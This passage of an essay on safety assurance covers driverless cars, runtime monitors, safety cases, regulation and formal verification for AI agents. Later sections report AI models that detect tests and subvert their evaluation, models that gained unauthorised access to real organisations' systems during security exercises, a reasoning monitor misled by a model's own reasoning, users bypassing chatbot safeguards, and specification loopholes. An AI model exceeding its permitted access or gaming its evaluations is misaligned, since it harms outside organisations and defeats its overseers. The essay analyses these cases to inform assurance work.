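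n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated without a prior. But an assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, which must grow 171-fold, and that takes 476 million miles. Starting at 50% takes 273 million miles, almost the same as having no prior, and starting at 95% takes none.

The saving therefore depends on the 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, which the method takes as given. Such confidence is hard to justify from development records and simulations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from backing up the car's learned parts with simpler safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They also say that nobody has yet shown how to justify priors strong enough for the safety people want from driverless cars. As with the doubt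 bound, no amount of failure-free driving will support a claim that the car is safer than the company originally aimed for, unless the assessor has grounds for a stronger prior belief.

To support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the same formula requires about 186 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.88 billion if there is one. With one death, an assessor who began by treating every rate as equally likely would need 1.15 billion. The increase is so large because the death changes which prior is least favourable. The new one puts the 90% on a car that is almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car belongs to the other 10%. Waymo has already had a fatal collision, so it could not use the figures for a record without deaths.

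### Gaps in the record

Even a cautious calculation can be too optimistic if the log omits important information. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor in a car that can fail either by intervening when it shouldn't or by missing a danger. In one of their examples, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. About 10 billion more correct decisions restore the assessor's 95% confidence if the log doesn't record which kind of failure it was, but the worst case requires about 10 trillion more if it does.

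The difference comes from what the assessor believed about each kind of failure. An assessor who vouched only for the total failure rate may have thought missed dangers were practically impossible. Seeing even one would then undermine the whole belief, and Salako and Muhammad found that no amount of later success would restore confidence. An assessor can avoid this by justifying a minimum rate for each kind of failure in advance, for example from the record of similar monitors.

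They also examined what happens when an assessor is not sure that the decisions are independent. A growing clean record at first raises the confidence that the method guarantees, but as the record gets longer still, that confidence falls towards zero. This is because a very long run of successes could also come from a long spell of easy conditions, such as months of dry weather, which would give little evidence of how well the monitor works in rain.

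### A simple monitor around a learned system

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler component that watches a learned system and overrides it when it is about to break a stated limit. Zheng and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a learned controller normally runs the machine and a verified safe controller takes over when the monitor detects a problem. In a self-driving car, the monitor might check only that the car can still stop before the nearest obstacle, which takes a few lines of arithmetic that engineers can prove correct.

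Engineers who add a second system usually can't multiply the two failure probabilities. If two camera networks each fail once in 1,000 cases, they will fail together more often than once in a million cases, because a foggy image is hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) point out in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that experiments with ordinary programs have shown the same thing. They also show that multiplication works if the second system is simple enough that it may have no faults.

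Suppose a learned system fails dangerously in 1 of 10,000 cases, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that its monitor is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one case. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect monitor, which is that it fails every time the learned system does. The combination then fails only if the learned system fails and the monitor is imperfect. Fog can make the learned system more likely to fail, but it can't affect whether the monitor contains a fault, which was fixed when engineers built it. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

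1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

With this result, about 30,000 clean cases can support the figure for the learned system, and a proof can support the figure for the monitor. A trial of the whole combination would need 3 million clean cases to support a figure of 1 in a million.

The result describes what an assessor should believe before knowing whether the monitor has a fault. If it has one, the failure probability may be as high as 1 in 10,000 in every car that carries it, so a fleet owner would face that risk in all the cars at once.

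Littlewood and Rushby's result also assumes that nothing can make both parts fail together, but a misunderstood requirement or a broken sensor that both rely on could. They therefore add a separate probability for shared faults and suggest 1 in 100,000, a figure borrowed from the limits that British nuclear assessors place on such claims. With that addition, the 1 in a million becomes about 1 in 91,000. Making the monitor ten times more trustworthy would improve this only to about 1 in 99,000, so engineers would do better to look for shared faults.

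Assessors are also unsure of the two probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby report a rule for handling this, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that the learned system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, and 90% confident that the monitor's chance of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, the assessor can be 85% confident that the combination fails less than once in 100 million cases. But the remaining doubt is 15%, so by the doubt bound the assessor can rely only on a failure probability of about 1 in 7 before seeing any trials.

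The approach also needs a guaranteed safe state, which *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* lists among its conditions, along with a perfect check on whether the main system is working. A reactor can reach a safe state by shutting down. A car can usually stop, although stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous, and an airliner in flight has no equivalent.

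### When the monitor is wrong

A monitor can work as its designers specified and still cause harm, because the limit it checks only approximates the real danger. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

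Attempts to prevent false alarms can also suppress real ones. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty computer had failed to send its commands to the pumps. An independent device was monitoring the fuel level, but the warning system blocked its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid needless warnings. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

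Multiplying probabilities doesn't help with needless interventions, since the monitor can cause those on its own. If a monitor checks a car's path ten times a second and brakes wrongly once in a million checks, the car will brake for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that engineers need either very strong evidence against false alarms or a response that does little harm when triggered by mistake.

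A monitor can respond more mildly by changing the learned system's command only as much as safety requires. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes this for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. It uses a function h that is positive when the equipment is within its limits and zero when it reaches them. The monitor picks the command closest to the one the AI requested while keeping h from shrinking faster than a set multiple of its current value.

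Suppose a reactor vessel must stay below 100 °C, so h = 100 − T, and the monitor limits the decrease in h to a tenth of its value per minute. At 60 °C the vessel may warm by up to 4 degrees per minute, and at 90 °C by up to 1. If the AI's command would warm the vessel by 3 degrees per minute, the monitor allows that rate at 60 °C but reduces it to 1 degree per minute at 90 °C. The permitted rate falls to zero as the vessel approaches 100 °C, so the temperature never passes the limit.

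The guarantee depends on an accurate temperature reading. If the thermometer reads 10 degrees low, the monitor will still allow warming of 1 degree per minute when the vessel is already at 100 °C. A car's monitor depends on perception in the same way, and Zheng and colleagues note that perception errors carry over into the scene description it checks. In Tempe, a monitor that compared the car's path with the woman's predicted path would have used the same wrong prediction as the rest of the software. A separate distance sensor that reacts to any solid object would have been more useful, though it would also have reacted to harmless objects more often.

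### Releasing a system in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which much of the evidence that would justify releasing a system comes only from releasing it. Developers can partly avoid this problem by limiting a new system's early use so that the risk stays acceptable, then using its safe operation to justify larger-scale use, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*.

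Evidence from before a car's release can still matter a great deal after the car has driven a million miles without a death. Suppose this evidence makes an assessor 90% confident that the car has no fault that will ever kill anyone, but the assessor has no idea how often it would kill if it does have one. After the million miles, the chance of a death in the next million is at most 2.6%, even on the least favourable assumption. If the company plans to drive nine million more miles before its next review, the limit for that period is 7.1%. Without this confidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an even chance of a death in the next million miles.

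Staging also limits the damage if the assessor is wrong. Suppose the car has a fault that kills someone every 100,000 miles on average. A small fleet driving 10,000 miles a day would cause about one death in ten days, and the company could then stop. A fleet driving five million miles a day would cause about 50 on the first day. Strigini (2023) makes this point about containing risk across a whole fleet.

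For the argument to work, each stage has to resemble the one before it. Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that Waymo was open to the public in ten US cities by early 2026 and planned to add London that year. Driving more miles in Phoenix would be a modest step from the existing record, but moving to London, where people drive on the left, is a much larger one, and the Phoenix record is little help in estimating how large. A software update raises the same problem. Salako and Muhammad cite methods that carry over some confidence from the old version, but these need evidence that the new version is an improvement.

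The company must also notice failures quickly and be willing to stop. Staging doesn't remove the risk to the first passengers and nearby pedestrians, who face the system when the least is known about it. The pedestrians usually haven't agreed to take part.

### Putting the argument in writing

Each of these methods depends on conditions that somebody has to check, and developers set out those conditions in a safety case. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommended such documents, which it called "dependability cases", for software in general. Developers should state exactly which properties they claim, what they assume about the system's surroundings and how dependable the system is, preferably as a number, and then show how the evidence supports each claim. The council expected most cases to need tests, analysis and process records together, since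 even a perfect test result is worthless if the company installs a different version of the software.

Suppose the developers of a driverless shuttle on a fixed route at a hospital claim that, in daylight and dry weather, it hits a person on no more than one trip in a million. A trial supports the claim that its camera network dangerously fails to detect someone on at most one trip in 10,000. A proof shows that a monitor will stop the shuttle before it hits any object its distance sensor detects. Records show that the installed software is the version that passed the trial, and a written procedure keeps the shuttle in its garage when it rains.

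An assessor can now question each link. For example, the distance sensor might not detect someone lying flat on the road, in which case the proof about the monitor still holds but doesn't help that person. The council recommended that a case be clear enough for outsiders to review it for at most a tenth of the cost of writing it. It also warned that developers usually can't put a case together after finishing the system, because the need for evidence should influence the design.

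The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) method shows developers how to write the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Richard Hawkins and colleagues published it in 2021. Each of its six stages has an argument template that developers must complete.

| AMLAS stage | What the developers do | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
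| Scoping | Take the safety requirements for the whole system and define the learned component's part in meeting them | The camera network has to find people on the route |
| Safety requirements | Turn these into requirements the component can be tested against | It must detect a person at 30 metres, in sun or shade |
| Data | Justify the data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | The images include wheelchairs, crutches and children |
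| Learning | Justify the choice of model and how they trained it | The network is small enough for the shuttle's computer |
| Verification | Check the model on data that its developers have not seen, or by proof | A separate team tests it on images from new days |
| Deployment | Test the component in the whole system and plan for its errors | The monitor stops the shuttle when the network misses someone |

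Much of this resembles aviation's learning assurance. The main difference is that AMLAS requires an argument at every stage, so developers must record that they checked their data and also explain why the data are good enough for this shuttle on this route. They must also justify how much evidence is enough, because AMLAS doesn't specify it. AMLAS starts from safety requirements that somebody else has written, so if those omit people lying on the road, developers can complete all six stages successfully and the shuttle will still be dangerous.

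### The UN regulation on driverless cars

Safety cases are now part of international vehicle rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules consist of two matching documents, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives late July 2026 as the date of entry into force and lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US as supporters.

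GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes rules that require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, which is a controlled process for the whole company. The manufacturer must also test its cars in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor and report on the cars after release. The rules therefore require evidence about the manufacturer's process and evidence from trials. A manufacturer could also use proofs to support particular claims in its safety case.

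Japan's representative explained to the forum in March 2026 that the drafters relied on these requirements more than on strict tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the text does not set a single performance threshold. This approach is sensible because a company could tune its cars to a fixed test, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of the officials who assess each case.

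As a general standard, the regulation requires a driverless system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Test drives before release are too short to show that a system meets this standard for deaths, so the safety case has to rely on other evidence, and monitoring after release is needed to check whether its conclusion was right. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology".

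### One-sided arguments

Critics object that people who write a safety case are arguing for a conclusion they already want. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence to the contrary. She would rather they try to show that it is unsafe.

The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people responsible for it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. Their reliance on that record made the analysis worse, and they missed the chance to find the design flaws that led to the fire.

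Defenders of safety cases reply that a company following a lifecycle standard has the same bias, because it also wants approval. The standard usually doesn't explain why following it should make the product safe, whereas a written argument at least gives an opponent something to attack. This is fair, but it helps only if there is an opponent with enough time and expertise. British nuclear regulators, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe, require a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software and how it was produced, and also require an independent assessment of the tests.

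Another remedy is to include objections to the argument in the document itself. Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires developers to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong, and to deal with each one. For the Nimrod, a defeater might have been that 30 years of flying don't rule out a fire from a rare fuel leak. Conservative Bayesian inference takes a similar approach to the numbers by using the least favourable interpretation of the evidence that the assessor's stated beliefs allow.

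Both remedies still depend on who applies them. Developers can list defeaters that are easy to answer, and an assessor who wants to approve a car can start with 90% confidence instead of 50% and require 200 million fewer miles of driving. Independent assessors should therefore choose the starting confidence and look for defeaters themselves, before they see how many miles or how much extra work their choices will require of the company.

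## Systems that have no fixed task

Aircraft networks, sepsis alarms and driverless cars each have one job, so their developers know roughly where they will work and what counts as a failure. A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. People use the same model to draft contracts, explain blood tests and write software. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The model's output selects an action, such as searching the web or running code. The program then carries out the action and includes the result in the model's next input.

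Nobody has a full specification for a system with no fixed task, or a settled list of its operating conditions. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) describe five ways in which agents break the assumptions of ordinary software testing. Repeating a test may give a different result. Parts that work separately may fail together. Goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial specifications. The agent's surroundings, including websites and other people's replies, keep changing. The agent's own behaviour can also drift after release as its memory fills up and its developers update it.

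Driverless cars have some of these problems too, but a car company can limit its fleet to a few cities with good weather. A company that sells a general-purpose model has much less control over what people ask the model to do.

### Why a benchmark is not a sample of use

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. A benchmark score gives a failure rate for real use only if the tasks are a random sample of what users will ask. Benchmark writers instead choose tasks that have clear right answers and are hard enough to separate one model from another. Even if many people ask a model to "sort out my inbox", the request makes a poor benchmark task because it has no clear right answer.

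A random sample of real requests would be better evidence, but it would only describe how people used the model when the sample was taken. People try harder tasks as models improve, and each product built on a model has its own users. Zhou (2026) also points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that when a supplier updates its model, a medical product that uses it may behave differently even if the product's own code hasn't changed.

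Users also adapt to the system. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions for one request in a million. A trial of 100,000 random requests has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Once somebody finds a wording that works and posts it online, the chatbot will fail nearly every time for people who want those instructions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, cite ChatGPT, which went through months of detailed evaluation before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

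### Tests that a model can recognise

The network that read chest X-rays could identify the hospital an image came from, and its score depended on that clue. A language model can likewise detect signs that a task is a test, such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy computer system. If its behaviour depends on those signs, trial results describe only how it behaves in trials.

Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests as tests and never causes harm in them. Only the other 1% provide evidence about real use, so 3,000 clean cases count as about 30. By the rule of three, they rule out only harm rates above 1 in 10, rather than above 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, clean cases provide no evidence about real use, however many there are. Dalrymple and colleagues are particularly concerned about a system that detects when it is being tested and uses this to subvert its evaluation.

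A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real surroundings as a test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four incidents of this general kind in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Models in a set of security exercises were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In seven runs, four different models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

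Anthropic at first attributed the incidents to a sincere error, because the models' written reasoning regularly called the surroundings simulated. It later decided that it had relied too much on that reasoning. Its researchers restarted the models from points in the original record and edited the evidence in front of them. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Claude Mythos 5, the most worrying case, acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as a real company and assumed that the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

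Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

That makes the 30% hard to interpret. To predict harm on real systems, engineers need to know how often a model mistakes a real system for a simulated one, and how often it then acts harmfully. A simulation can measure only the second. If the newer models made the mistake in one real task in 1,000 and then behaved as they did in the exercise, they would do harm in about 3 tasks in 10,000, or about 3 in 100 if they made it in one task in ten. They might also do harm on systems they had recognised as real, as Opus 4.7 did.

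Anthropic's tests before release had not warned of behaviour this serious. None of its security exercises had set a task with no permitted solution in an environment that showed signs of being both real and simulated. The company has added such tests but thinks other gaps probably remain. It calls building tests that represent real use an open research problem. Even counting past failures was difficult. A first search of about 141,000 records led to three of the incidents but missed a group of records that contained the fourth. A later search of about 481 million records found all four and nothing else as serious.

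The open internet connection was an ordinary mistake that a routine check could have caught, and Anthropic believes that isolating the exercises properly would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic's researchers also searched training data and earlier models for the source of the models' biased reasoning. They found no definite cause, though more training on good conduct reduced such reasoning. An assessor who inspected the development records beforehand would probably have found no error behind it to correct.

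### A proof about the output

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that no amount of testing can justify enough confidence in very capable systems. Their alternative, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. The table shows how these might work for an AI that schedules power stations.

| Part | What it does | Power station example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world | Demand will be between 90 and 110 megawatts, and at most one station will fail |
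| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | Supply never falls below demand |
| Verifier | Checks that an output meets the specification, if the world model is right | Proves that a proposed schedule always supplies enough |

If the AI proposes running three 60-megawatt stations, the verifier accepts the plan, because any two of them supply 120 megawatts. It rejects a plan to run two 70-megawatt stations, because one failure would leave only 70.

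The verifier can check each proposed plan before anyone carries it out, without analysing the AI's weights, so the AI can be far larger than any network today's verifiers can handle. The guarantee may also be a limit on the probability of harm, such as 1%, instead of a promise that nothing will go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part of their proposal. World models range from none at all, through learned simulators that nobody can interpret, to models with a proved connection to the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to check. Dalrymple and colleagues compare their proposal to the development of bridge engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers could rely on physics,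 but critics doubt that anything similar exists for most of what AI does.

### Does the world model match the world?

Andrew Dickson disputes the proposal premise by premise in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answers Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson's most basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, which may not match the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the verification covered faults in the program, not the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only around 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

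Ammann replies that a world model can be true without being exact. The power station model allows for any demand from 90 to 110 megawatts, so it doesn't need a precise forecast. For the same reason, Ammann rejects Dickson's claim that a proof needs complete measurements of the world's starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

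Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate. That is correct, but moving a problem can make it easier. Grid operators can check the range of 90 to 110 megawatts against years of demand records, whereas no comparable record exists for everything that might follow from a chatbot's advice.

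Allowing for more possibilities also makes a system less useful. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating the 36 trillion cells of a human body, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. For viruses, Ammann proposes the cruder test of rejecting any sequence whose proteins might let a virus into human cells. This does not require simulating a whole body, but Ammann concedes that it is still beyond current capabilities and would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

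This drawback may become too serious when the model has to cover human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could specify a set of possible human behaviours, and that the verifier could require safety for all of them. If the set includes readers who misuse or misunderstand whatever they read, no chatbot answer will pass, but if it leaves them out, the proof doesn't cover some real people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology. Ammann accepts that the approach suits well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, and does not consider it promising for chatbots. That is a large concession, since chatbots are among the most widely used general-purpose systems.

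### How long a guarantee lasts, and what it applies to

Dickson expects any guarantee about the physical world to cover only short periods. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that shows why. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 1,000, this minimum is 99% for ten steps and 37% for 1,000.

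Ammann answers that a short guarantee is enough if a simpler backup controller can always take over. The verifier then only has to prove that the system will still be recoverable a step or two ahead. This works well for a drone that can slow down and land, but not for an agent that sends a confidential email, because no backup controller can undo the disclosure.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them, or to a chatbot they reach over the internet. Ammann proposes cryptographic checks that tie a proof to a particular system. These could identify the software that is running, but Ammann acknowledges that the buyer must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

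A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepted that engineers can prove that a program does what its owner wants, but argued that proving it never harms anything else is much harder. The specification would have to cover every way other systems could break, including through undiscovered bugs. The 2026 incidents illustrate the difficulty, since they harmed organisations that had no part in the exercises.

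Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, replied in the same discussion that his focus is on protecting infrastructure against AI attacks. Engineers would then prove that a bank's software keeps its keys secret from a stated class of attackers, instead of proving that an AI will never attack a bank. The requirement for the bank's software is much easier to write down, but the proof protects only systems that engineers have rebuilt this way.

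### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed. The programme set out to show that advanced AI could be useful in industry under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

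The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper, because general models were likely to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million intended for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

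Cybersecurity is now the first priority. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for the tools, but most of what the plan describes had not yet been built. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it can't yet show whether Dickson or Ammann is right.

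### What AI-written proofs change

In the discussion of Dickson's article, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it writes the proofs in formal languages such as Lean, in which a small, trusted program checks every step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. An engineer who uses the proof has to trust only the checker and the statement it checked, not the AI that found the proof.

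This greatly strengthens one premise of the case for proof, that proofs are practical to produce. Engineers had already verified a few large pieces of software, such as seL4, the core of an operating system, but this took a great deal of expert labour. If AI does that work, engineers can ask for proofs about many more firewalls, runtime monitors and control programs, and for new ones whenever the code changes.

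Making proofs about programs easier to produce doesn't make a language model's own weights easy to analyse. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion weights far too large for useful verification. One alternative is to extract what a network has learned as an ordinary program and prove properties of that program. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, another co-author of the proposal, describes doing this for a network that had learned to add numbers, which he calls a toy example. Nobody knows whether a language model's behaviour can be reduced to a program that people can read.

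The world model and the specification are as uncertain as before. A famous mathematical problem has an exact statement that experts have studied for years, but there is no such statement of "the agent handles email safely". A proof checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. For example, if the specification for a chemical plant requires that the gas alarm never sound, a control program can meet it by switching the alarm off, and a proof that the program meets the specification would be valid.

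Dalrymple argues that a proof is much harder for an AI to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is true when the statement being proved is right. With the gas alarm, the loophole is in the statement, and an AI that is better at finding proofs may also be better at finding loopholes. Ammann recognises this in his plan, writing that as verification expands, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

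Dickson, who thinks AI will do little for modelling and specification until it is already dangerously capable, seems too pessimistic about drafting. AI can already write large programs, and Ammann reasonably expects it to propose models, find contradictions in them and produce counterexamples. But a person still has to recognise that the disabled alarm is not what anyone wanted. People also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, however fast the prover is.

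### Limits around the model

Zheng and colleagues take a middle position. They advise engineers to use the language model as an assistant whose output other software checks, instead of trying to make the model itself the trusted part of a machine. Each learned component has a contract that states the conditions it assumes and the properties its output should have under them. A camera component's contract might list the light levels at which its detections are reliable and require it to report "unknown" at other levels. Engineers can then measure how often the component meets its contract and prove properties of the rest of the system, much as Peper and colleagues did with their camera network.

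The same approach can work for office agents. Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds only through a payment program that rejects any payment above £100. Engineers can prove that this limit holds whatever text the model produces. But the agent could still pay one customer £100 fifty times, just as the collision-avoidance networks could give a series of individually acceptable instructions that ended in a crash. A second limit of £1,000 a day would prevent this, and engineers could prove that this limit holds too.

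Neither proof shows that the refunds go to the right customers, so the shop also needs a trial. The limits make the trial easier because the shop can lose at most £1,000 a day, so it can tolerate a higher failure rate.

Mirto and colleagues argue that such a trial should cover whole sequences of actions. Rare errors add up over a long task, as they do in a long plan based on an imperfect world model. But some agents notice and correct their errors, so counting errors step by step can make an agent look worse than it is. Engineers need to run complete tasks to find out how often an agent fails. For products whose supplier may change the model, Zhou recommends keeping a fixed set of test requests and rerunning it after each update.

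The limits should not depend on the model's own account of what it is doing. When Anthropic tried several monitors on the records of the 2026 incidents, new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. A backup system that relies on the main system's broken sensor has the same weakness.

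Engineers can state a requirement such as "no traffic leaves the exercise network" exactly and check it without examining the model. In the 2026 exercises, the instructions described this limit but the network didn't enforce it. Developers can't isolate an agent that has to search the web or answer customers. They can restrict which accounts and tools it uses, but they still need trials to find out what it does within those limits.

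Those trials also go out of date. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers on validating agents. Of these, 105 mainly concerned how agents behave, and only 14 concerned whether evidence about an agent stays valid over time. A developer who updates an agent every few weeks therefore has little research on how much of the old evidence still applies.
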